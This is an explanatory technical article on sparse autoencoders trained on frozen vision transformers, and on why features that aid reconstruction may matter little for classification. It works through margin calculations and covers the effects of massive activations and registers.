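# Sparse autoencoders trained on frozen vision transformers: do their features matter for classification?

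## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a frozen vision transformer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal vectors of a larger network as sums of a few components from a long list. Researchers use SAEs to interpret networks whose internal numbers mean little on their own. The method became popular with language models, and since about 2024 researchers have also applied it to vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. They fit the SAE after training the transformer and freezing its weights, so the transformer itself does not change. The SAE describes each image by its active components, but it is an open question how much those components have to do with the class the transformer predicts.

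### From an image to a class score

A vision transformer (ViT) treats an image as a sequence of square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took the transformer from language processing and fed it these patches instead of words. With a patch size of 16, the network cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each made up of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length. The network then adds a position embedding, since nothing else in the vector records where the patch was in the image. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The network also puts a CLS token (short for "classification") at the front of the sequence, so 197 tokens enter the first block. The CLS token belongs to no part of the image and starts out the same for every photograph.

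Each block updates the tokens in two steps. Write $X$ for the matrix of all tokens and LN for layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard mean and spread:

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad X_{\mathrm{next}} = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(X')).$$

Attention moves information between tokens by giving each one a weighted mix of vectors from the whole sequence, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. The MLP, a feed-forward network with two layers, then works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream and usually fit SAEs to it. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 blocks and token vectors of length 768; the "Large" model has 24 blocks and token vectors of length 1,024. From here on, *activation* means the vector for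 one token at one layer for one image.

After the last block, the network normalises the CLS token and passes the result, $y$, to the classification head, which computes one score, or logit, per class. With a linear head, the logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot y + b_c$, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Patch tokens affect the prediction only through the information that attention moves from them into the CLS token. In this design, patch activations after the final block cannot affect the output, so anyone who wants to connect patch activations to a class has to take them from an earlier layer.

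### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers call a single coordinate of an activation, in the residual stream or inside an MLP, a neuron. Most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several different things, which makes an activation hard to interpret one neuron at a time. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and found that each neuron corresponds to several things that are often unrelated, such as ships and cars. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe neurons that fire for a wide range of objects, from cellphones to rulers.

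The standard explanation comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined InceptionV1, an older image classifier without attention. One layer had a clean car detector, a neuron that combined windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer had no such neuron, and the network instead spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and explained it as a way to save neurons. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals.

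For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron's value is 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so that value alone doesn't distinguish the second feature from the third. The two neurons' values together identify the feature if only one is active at a time, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons when the features are sparse.

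The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the general superposition hypothesis that a model encodes $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $m \gg d$. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in small artificial networks. They expected superposition to occur in real models, but were much less sure that the detailed geometry would carry over.

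If the hypothesis is right, the units to look for are directions, with many more directions than neurons and only a few active at once. A set with more directions than dimensions is called an *overcomplete* dictionary. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list three conditions that SAE research commonly aims for: the dictionary has far more directions than dimensions, no two directions overlap much, and only a few contribute to any one activation. They also point out that a dictionary can meet all three conditions without its directions matching anything a person would recognise.

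### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of length $d$ into a much longer code $z$ of length $m$, in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset that usually starts near the centre of the activations. For each entry of the code, the encoder takes the dot product of the centred activation and a learned weight vector, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets negative or small values to zero. The decoder then adds a *decoder direction* $d_i$, scaled by $z_i$, for each active entry $z_i$. A *feature* is one entry of the code together with its decoder direction, and the *dictionary* is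 the full set of decoder directions.

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while encouraging sparsity. The older way to encourage it is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss and uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ (negative values become zero, positive values pass). This penalty shrinks every active feature, including those that ought to be active. For example, suppose the centred activation is exactly $a\,d_1$, with $d_1$ of length one. The loss is then $(a - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1$, and its minimum lies at $z_1 = a - \lambda/2$, below the true strength $a$. Training could also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the codes to match. Researchers prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length one.

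TopK drops the penalty, so the loss is the squared error alone. The encoder instead keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that on language models this gave better reconstructions than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity. Its drawback is that every activation gets the same number of features, so a blank patch of sky gets as many as a crowded street. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the $n \times k$ largest entries across $n$ activations. An activation can then have more or fewer than $k$ features, and in their test on the language model GPT-2 Small the number ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that an image's features do not depend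 on which other images are processed with it.

Sparse coding appears to make single units respond to more similar images, even without increasing the number of units. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In five layers of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature of a BatchTopK SAE with no more features than the layer had neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

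### Reconstruction error, L0 and dead features

Three numbers describe how well an SAE has trained. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) divides the squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

An FVU of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of one means it is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Some papers report $R^2$, which is one minus the FVU. *L0* is the number of active features per activation, usually given as an average. For a dictionary of a given size, fewer active features mean a larger reconstruction error.

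A low FVU at a low L0 does not prove that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by having a direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

A *dead feature* is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and they found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. With a ReLU, a feature dies when no input gives it a value above zero. With TopK, a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest on at least one input to stay alive. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that when the mean activation is far larger than the variation around it, a feature's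 rank depends almost entirely on how well it aligns with the mean, regardless of the input. With 8,192 features and $k = 64$, the share of dead features then approaches 99.2%.

A dead feature's activation is always zero, so it receives no gradient and ordinary training cannot revive it. Gao and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead.

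### From stored activations to pictures

Researchers first choose a layer and token type. CLS activations summarise the whole image, while patch activations show where in the image a feature is active. Pach and colleagues took CLS tokens from several depths of a CLIP model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) sampled patch tokens at random, subtracted the mean and scaled each vector to length one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used every token from the eleventh of CLIP's twelve blocks and expanded 768 dimensions into 49,152 features.

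The researcher then runs a large set of images through the ViT, trains the SAE on the resulting activations, and freezes the SAE as well. For example, in *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs on DINOv3-L/16, a "Large" ViT with 16-pixel patches that was trained on images without labels.

| | Patch SAE | CLS SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per image | 256 | 1 |
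| Layer | penultimate | final |
| Length of activation | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Number of features | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Sparsity | BatchTopK, k = 32 | BatchTopK, k = 32 |
| Activations in training, counting repeats | 25 or 100 million, depending on the dataset | 2 million |

On average, about 0.2% of the patch features are active on any one patch. Between 0 and 55 of the 16,384 features died, depending on the dataset. Another 363 to 473 were "dense", meaning active on more than 1% of patches. In the same study, raw squared errors lie between 62 and 115 for DINOv3 and between 0.26 and 0.35 for SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text. Comparing how well the SAEs reconstruct also requires the variance of each model's activations, which FVU takes into account.

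The last step is to find out what a feature stands for, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. For patch features, Lim and colleagues average the activation over an image's patches, keep the images with the highest averages, and highlight the patches responsible. Although they trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their features also retrieved consistent content from other datasets that contained it. However, Gu and colleagues note that two properties that occur in the same places, such as the colour and texture of the same feathers, produce nearly identical top images. To tell such properties apart, they alter a feature and decode the altered activations back into a picture.

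### What "frozen" and "post-hoc" mean for the gradients

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the ViT and $\phi$ those of the SAE. *Frozen* means that $\theta$ no longer changes, so the activation $x$ of a given image is a constant, as much a piece of data as the image itself. *Post-hoc* means that the fitting of $\phi$ starts after the training of $\theta$ has ended. Each training step of the SAE, with step size $\eta$, is

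$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, \nabla_{\phi}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\phi} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity and auxiliary terms}\Big].$$

The bracket contains no label, logit or classification loss. Two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well and are equally sparse have the same loss, even if only one preserves the predicted classes. Class information can enter the dictionary only indirectly, to the extent that $x$ already contains it. *ClasSAE* (2026) calls this a liability for anyone interested in particular classes, because matching features to classes then takes a separate step after training.

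Training the SAE sends no gradient into the ViT's weights $\theta$, so the ViT's activations do not adapt to the dictionary, and the ViT does not learn to compute with the SAE's features. In normal operation, the next block receives the original $x$, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE affects the ViT's computation only when a researcher replaces $x$ with a reconstruction or an edited activation.

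### Two kinds of frozen model

Some frozen ViTs were trained on class labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs with the classification head attached to the CLS token throughout, so the classification loss shaped both the head and the activations it takes as input. The SAE's own loss still contains no labels, but the SAE has to reconstruct activations from a network trained entirely to separate classes.

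Other backbones are trained without a fixed list of classes. Self-supervised models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. CLIP learns from pairs of images and texts, and its training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs. For a self-supervised model, the classifier can be a linear head fitted to the frozen output after training. CLIP also allows zero-shot classification, in which the text encoder embeds the class names and the prediction is the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. These text embeddings replace the head's weights $w_c$. Lim and colleagues, for instance, built them by putting each ImageNet class name into 80 stock phrases.

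CLIP can also be fine-tuned, and then it is no longer frozen. A common method trains a linear head and updates the vision encoder along with it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) adopts and modifies this method. An SAE trained before fine-tuning describes the encoder as it was then.

When the classifier is attached later, one set of features serves many tasks, so whether the model uses a feature depends on the task. A feature for yellow may determine whether an image is classified as a goldfinch or a sparrow but be irrelevant to telling birds from buses, even though the backbone, SAE and image are the same.

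### Four properties of a feature

Lim and colleagues compare two pictures of hens. A "hen" feature is active on the bird in both, while other features, including "yellow" and "net", are active in only one. We can consider the "net" feature using a similar, imagined photograph of a hen behind wire netting.

The netting feature may well *help reconstruction*. The netting crosses most of the picture, so many patch activations contain a component for it, and removing the feature raises the squared error in all of those patches. Checking this requires only the activations and the SAE.

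A feature is *interpretable* if a person can recognise what activates it, for instance if its top images all show nets. This is harder to measure. Chiaburu and colleagues use a language model to propose a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, then predict from that proposed meaning how strongly the feature activates on other patches. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Standard measures, including reconstruction quality and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so an SAE with an excellent FVU can still have features that people can't interpret.

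Suppose most hens in the dataset live in coops. The "net" feature then *predicts the label*, since "hen" is a better guess when the feature is active than when it is not. Lim and colleagues measure something close to this with label entropy. They add up a feature's activation over its top images separately for each class, turn the sums into proportions and compute their entropy, which is zero when all the images belong to one class. Label entropy describes the feature and the dataset, since the calculation doesn't use the classification head.

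Whether the *model uses* the feature depends on the head and the blocks before it. The logit for "hen" might depend on the comb and feathers, and hardly change when the "net" component is removed from the activations. Stevens and colleagues note that a correlation between activations and a human concept does not prove that the concept drives the model's behaviour. They give the example of a blue plumage feature in a bird classifier, and propose suppressing it to see whether the predicted species changes.

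None of the four guarantees another. The "hen" feature could be easy to name and active almost only on hens, yet removing it might not change the prediction because other features carry the same information. Removing a feature whose top images look unrelated, however, may change the prediction.

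## Why can a feature help reconstruction and do little for classification?

A feature's contribution to reconstruction depends on how strongly it is active, but its effect on the predicted class also depends on its decoder direction. A strongly active feature whose direction favours no class over another makes up much of the activation but hardly changes the prediction. A short calculation shows this for an SAE on the CLS token just before the classification head. Some vision transformers have a related imbalance in their middle layers, where a single direction holds nearly all of the variance.

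### Squared error and margin

Let $x$ be the CLS activation after the last block. The *margin* is the logit of the predicted class $c$ minus the logit of its strongest rival $r$, so the prediction changes when the margin falls below zero. Only the final layer normalisation and the linear head lie between $x$ and the logits. Besides standardising the activation's mean and spread, layer normalisation applies a learned gain and offset to each coordinate. Its only step that isn't linear is the division by the standard deviation. If we hold the standard deviation fixed at its value for this image, the margin is

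$$M(x) = (w_c - w_r)\cdot x + b .$$

Here $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the head's weights multiplied by the fixed factors of the normalisation, and $b$ collects all the constants. We call $w_c - w_r$ the class-difference vector.

Now suppose that the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are perpendicular to one another. The strength $z_j$ of feature $j$ is then the component of the centred activation along $d_j$. Adding the feature to the reconstruction has two effects:

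$$\text{squared error falls by } z_j^2, \qquad \text{margin changes by } z_j\,(w_c - w_r)\cdot d_j = z_j\,\lVert w_c - w_r\rVert \cos\theta_j ,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between $d_j$ and the class-difference vector. Ranking features by their help to reconstruction means ranking them by $z_j$. Ranking them by their effect on the margin means ranking them by $z_j\,|\cos\theta_j|$. The two rankings differ only because the angles differ. The *reconstruction-task gap* is the resulting difference between the features that matter most for rebuilding activations and those that matter most for the predicted class.

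In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The number of classes also matters. With ten classes, the class-difference vectors span at most nine dimensions, and a feature that lies entirely in the remaining 759 or more can be arbitrarily strong without changing any margin. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the class-difference vectors can span the whole space, and a feature that is irrelevant to one pair of classes may separate another pair.

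In an overcomplete dictionary, the directions can't all be perpendicular. The formula for the margin still holds, because the decoder adds up its directions. The formula for the error gains a term. If $e$ is the full reconstruction's error, removing feature $j$ raises the squared error by $z_j^2 + 2 z_j\, e\cdot d_j$. Removing several features at once adds more terms, because overlapping directions can reinforce or cancel one another.

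### A strong background and a weak beak

Suppose an SAE represents a photograph of a bird with two features, one for the background and one for the beak. The class-difference vector between the correct species and the highest-scoring incorrect species has length 1, and the bias $b$ is −0.5.

| Feature | Strength | Reduction in squared error | Dot product with class-difference vector | Contribution to margin |
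|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 10 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Beak | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With both features, the margin is 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.9, and the model predicts the correct species. If we keep only the background feature, the margin is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the model predicts the rival species. The reconstruction is still good: assuming the activations have mean zero, this activation has squared length 104 and the missing part has squared length 4, so the FVU is about 3.8%. If we keep only the beak feature, the FVU is 96%, but the margin is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the prediction is still correct.

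A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ would keep the background feature, since doing so minimises its loss. An L1 penalty, which lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$, has a similar effect. With $\lambda = 4$, it reduces the beak feature to zero and leaves the background feature at 8.

Class information is even easier to lose when it is spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified activation with one stable direction and random variation spread evenly over many others, again with an orthonormal dictionary. The more directions share the variation, the smaller it is in each, so TopK, which selects by size, is less likely to keep it. In the bird example, sixteen features of strength 0.5 would have the same combined length as the beak feature, but each would affect the squared error only a sixteenth as much.

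Removing the beak feature shortens the activation only from 10.2 to 10, so layer normalisation would divide by almost the same number and holding the scale fixed makes little difference. Removing the background feature shortens it from 10.2 to 2. Layer normalisation would then magnify what is left about fivefold, and the margin would be roughly 5.6 instead of 0.7. A strong feature can therefore affect the margin through the scale even if its direction is neutral between the classes. Rescaling multiplies all the class differences by the same factor, so it can alter the decision only by changing their weight relative to the constants in $b$.

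For an SAE at an earlier layer, attention and MLP blocks lie between the feature and the logits, and no single class-difference vector describes their effect. The gradient of the margin can replace that vector for small changes, but removing a strong feature is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect accurately.

### Why near-perfect reconstruction keeps the decision

The mismatch has a limit. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the scale is again fixed, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

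$$|M(x) - M(\hat{x})| = |(w_c - w_r)\cdot(x - \hat{x})| \le \lVert w_c - w_r\rVert\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert .$$

The margin can't change by more than the length of the class-difference vector times the length of the error. If this product is smaller than the margin for every rival class, the prediction stays the same. In the bird example, the original margin is 0.9 and the class-difference vector has length one, so no error shorter than 0.9 can make this rival win. An error of length 0.9 corresponds to an FVU of about 0.8%. The decision flipped at an FVU of 3.8%, but it could not have flipped at 0.5%, whatever the SAE left out.

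Most errors change the margin much less than the bound allows. An error of length 2 in a random direction in 768 dimensions would typically change the margin by about 0.07. Leaving out the beak feature is also an error of length 2, but it changes the margin by 1.2. Two reconstructions with the same FVU can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy, depending on whether the missing part points along a class difference, so researchers have to measure the loss of accuracy on the model.

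As reconstruction improves, the risk of wrong predictions shrinks, but the problem of which features get dictionary capacity and researchers' attention remains. Training allocates the dictionary's limited capacity according to squared error. In the bird example, a researcher who looks at the strongest features will see the background first, even if the SAE keeps both features and reconstructs the activation perfectly. The background accounts for 25 times as much squared error as the beak, but a sixth as much of the margin.

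### The same mismatch in pixels

The idea that reconstruction and classification may need different information is older than SAEs for vision transformers. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) studied it for autoencoders that compress the images themselves. Its theory starts with a linear encoder that reduces each image to $K$ numbers. A linear decoder rebuilds the pixels from these numbers, a linear head predicts the label from them, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction counts in the combined loss. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the best solution is ordinary least-squares prediction of the labels. When $\lambda$ is very large, it is principal component analysis, which keeps the $K$ directions with the most pixel variance.

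Balestriero and LeCun proved when the choice of $\lambda$ makes no difference. Their condition compares two matrices, one recording how similar every pair of images is in pixels and the other how similar their labels are. The two objectives are aligned if and only if the $K$ leading eigenvectors of each matrix span the same space. This means the main ways in which the images differ must also be the main ways in which their labels differ. Balestriero and LeCun report that real datasets never meet this condition exactly, so they also defined a score between zero and one for partial alignment.

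They then tested the idea on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, by training and testing a convolutional classifier on images projected onto part of the pixel space. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which hold only 20%. The two sets of directions overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%, but the result still shows that the share of pixel variance is a poor guide to the amount of class information.

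The mismatch between reconstruction and classification depends on the images. The two were well aligned for datasets without backgrounds, even when $K$ was only 20% of the number of pixel values. Alignment fell when the number of classes rose from 10 to 100 for similar images, and it was poor for TinyImageNet, which has more varied scenes. This agrees with the bird example, in which the background drew the reconstruction away from the class.

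In another experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, one with an added classification loss and one without. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%, so the code could contain much more class information without making reconstruction worse. End-to-end SAEs, which add the frozen model's output to the training loss, rely on a similar gain being possible.

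All these results concern pixels, so they apply to a ViT's activations only by analogy. A trained ViT may have enlarged the differences between classes and shrunk other variation, such as lighting and background. If so, the strongest directions in its activations could be much closer to the class differences than the strongest directions in pixel space. The codes in these experiments were also dense and shorter than the input, while an SAE's code is sparse and longer than its input. Whether a few directions dominate a real ViT's activations has to be measured separately.

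### One direction with 96% of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a strong case of such dominance in DINOv2-base, a self-supervised ViT. They ran 512 training images from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, through the model and collected the patch activations after layer 8. The first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, held 96.2% of the variance. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 6,144 features and an average L0 of 32. On separate test images, the FVU was 0.013, which looks excellent, but outside the first principal component it was 0.343, about 26 times as high.

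Both numbers can be right because the FVU is an average weighted by variance. The error along the first principal component and the error perpendicular to it add up by Pythagoras' theorem. If $w_1$ is the component's share of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{outside}} .$$

The SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total FVU is about 0.038 × 0.343 = 0.013. In the bird example, the background feature also accounts for about 96% of the squared length. Leaving out the beak gives a total FVU of only 3.8%, although the FVU outside the background direction is 100%.

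A low total FVU alone can't establish that little information is missing, though researchers often take it as a sign of that. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, trained an SAE on 768-dimensional patch activations, explained 99.78% of the variance, and concluded that the code preserves most of the information. That may well be true of this model, but if a single direction held 99% of the variance, the SAE could get the same score with an FVU of 0.22 outside that direction.

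### Massive activations and registers

The dominant direction comes from a small number of unusual patch tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) linked irregular spots in the attention maps of large ViTs to patch tokens with extremely high norms. These tokens tend to come from background patches that look much like their neighbours. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found fewer than four very large values, called *massive activations*, in "Large" versions of CLIP and DINOv2. These activations always occupy the same coordinates, and their size hardly changes from image to image.

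A nearly constant value can dominate the variance because only a few tokens have it. Suppose 2% of patches contain an extra component 35 times as long as an ordinary activation, and the ordinary activations have a variance of 1. The variance along the extra component is then 0.02 × 0.98 × 35² ≈ 24, or 96% of the total of 25. Subtracting the mean activation doesn't remove the extra component, because the mean is far too small for the outlier tokens and slightly too large for all the others. Most of the variance then reflects which patches are outliers and is little help in distinguishing one image from another.

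Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to their source in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly released version of CLIP. The high norms appeared after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high values on the outlier patches. Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers anywhere in the image by copying the highest values of such neurons to another patch and setting them to zero elsewhere.

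This also gave them a way to move the outliers out of the image. A *register* is an extra token that, like the CLS token, belongs to no patch. Darcet and colleagues trained ViTs with registers from the start, and the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens. Jiang and colleagues instead added an empty token to a finished model and redirected the high values there, which requires no training. Delisle and Tan tried both methods on DINOv2-base:

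| Model and SAE | Variance in first component | Total FVU | FVU outside first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Standard model, first component removed before SAE training | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.333 |
| Register added afterwards, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Register added afterwards, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Model trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

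With pretrained registers, the total FVU and the FVU outside the first component nearly agree. Compared with the standard model, the FVU outside the first component rises only from 0.343 to 0.441, while the total FVU is 33 times as high. Comparing only the totals would exaggerate how much worse the SAE has become, because the standard model's SAE achieved its low total FVU mostly by reconstructing the outliers.

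The size of this effect depends on the model and the layer. Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in a "Large" masked autoencoder, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found high-norm tokens at the output of small models such as OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S, but none at the output of DINOv2-base. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's 96% figure, which comes from a middle layer of DINOv2-base, but we can't assume that figure holds at the last layer. Delisle and Tan also didn't fit an SAE to the CLS token, which many classifiers read.

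### Does the model need the massive component?

A ViT can depend on the massive component without using it to tell classes apart. Sun and colleagues set the two largest massive activations in a CLIP ViT-L to zero at the layer where they first appear, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped sharply. When they instead set both to their averages over many images, accuracy hardly changed. The model depends on a large value in that position, but the value can be the same for every image. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like a constant bias term in attention.

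Jiang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different method. Setting the responsible neurons to zero reduced OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, while moving their high values to an added register left it unchanged at 71.3%. So removing a feature that reconstructs the massive component can greatly reduce accuracy even if the feature doesn't distinguish between any two classes. Such a loss shows that later layers depend on the component, but it doesn't show that the feature is evidence for the predicted class.

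The outlier tokens contain class information as well as massive values. Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2 ViT-L/14. On ImageNet, accuracy was 84.5% with an outlier token, 85.6% with the CLS token and 73.3% with a patch from the centre of the image. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that outlier tokens gave higher accuracy than normal patches in DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. However, because these classifiers were newly trained, their accuracy doesn't show how much of the information in a token the original model uses.

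Sun and colleagues tested whether DINOv2's classification depends on what its registers contain about the image. They replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which erases all information about the particular image. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across the four sizes of DINOv2, and for the "Base" model it rose from 84.8% to 85.0%. So a register can predict the label well even though the model's classification doesn't depend on the register's information about the image. Similarly, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that giving a newly trained classifier the registers in addition to the CLS token and the average patch didn't improve accuracy beyond chance variation. This suggests that the registers mostly repeat information available elsewhere.

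SAE features show a comparable pattern. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained SAEs on the final-layer patch tokens of three CLIP models. They shifted each image by one patch and separated the features whose activity followed the image content from those whose activity moved unpredictably. The unstable features were active mainly on outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation was 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 on other patches. They then subtracted one group or the other from the activations and trained a new linear classifier each time.

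| ImageNet accuracy | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 | CLIP-L/14-336px |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 74.8% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Unstable features removed | 75.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| Stable features removed | 64.9% | 78.3% | 82.9% |

Removing the unstable features slightly improved accuracy in all three models, although they account for most of the SAE's activity on the highest-norm tokens. Removing the stable features lowered accuracy in the first two models but raised it in the third, so stability isn't a general guide to which features carry class information. Ro and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so the results reflect the label information in the features, not how CLIP itself uses them.

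Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, did intervene in the model. They trained separate SAEs on the outlier tokens of DINOv2-small and on the registers of its counterpart with registers. Removing the five most active features from the outlier tokens reduced the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations by 0.31%, while removing the five most active from the registers reduced it by 48%. However, removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47%, so the effect hardly depends on which register features are removed. Some of it may come from replacing the registers with imperfect reconstructions. The tokens in the outlier experiment may also not be outliers. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, a rule that selects tokens whether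 or not any stand out, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outliers at the output of DINOv2-small. Neither result measures the effect on the predicted class.

### Why "important" features can be accidents of training

A dominant direction also causes trouble for feature ablation, which removes one feature and measures how much the output changes. Delisle and Tan proved that a TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction perfectly in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The SAE can use one feature along $v$, or two features that lean away from it on opposite sides:

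$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u .$$

If both features are equally active, their parts along $u$ cancel and only $v$ remains. The reconstruction loss is zero for any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and any choice of $u$, so which pair of features the SAE learns depends on chance in the training run.

Suppose the background component of strength 10 in the bird example is split in this way, with $\theta$ = 60 degrees, and $u$ has a dot product of 0.3 with the class-difference vector. Each feature then has a strength of 10. The first adds 2.7 to the margin and the second subtracts 2.5, so together they add 0.2, exactly as the single background feature did. But removing only the first feature lowers the margin by 2.7, more than twice the effect of the beak, because nothing then cancels the part of the second feature along $u$. A different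 training run might use another $u$ and produce a different pair of apparently important features.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same language-model activations from different random starting points. They counted a feature as shared if another run contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five models with a dominant first component, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest measured effects had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four language models, removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage, as the cancellation account predicts.

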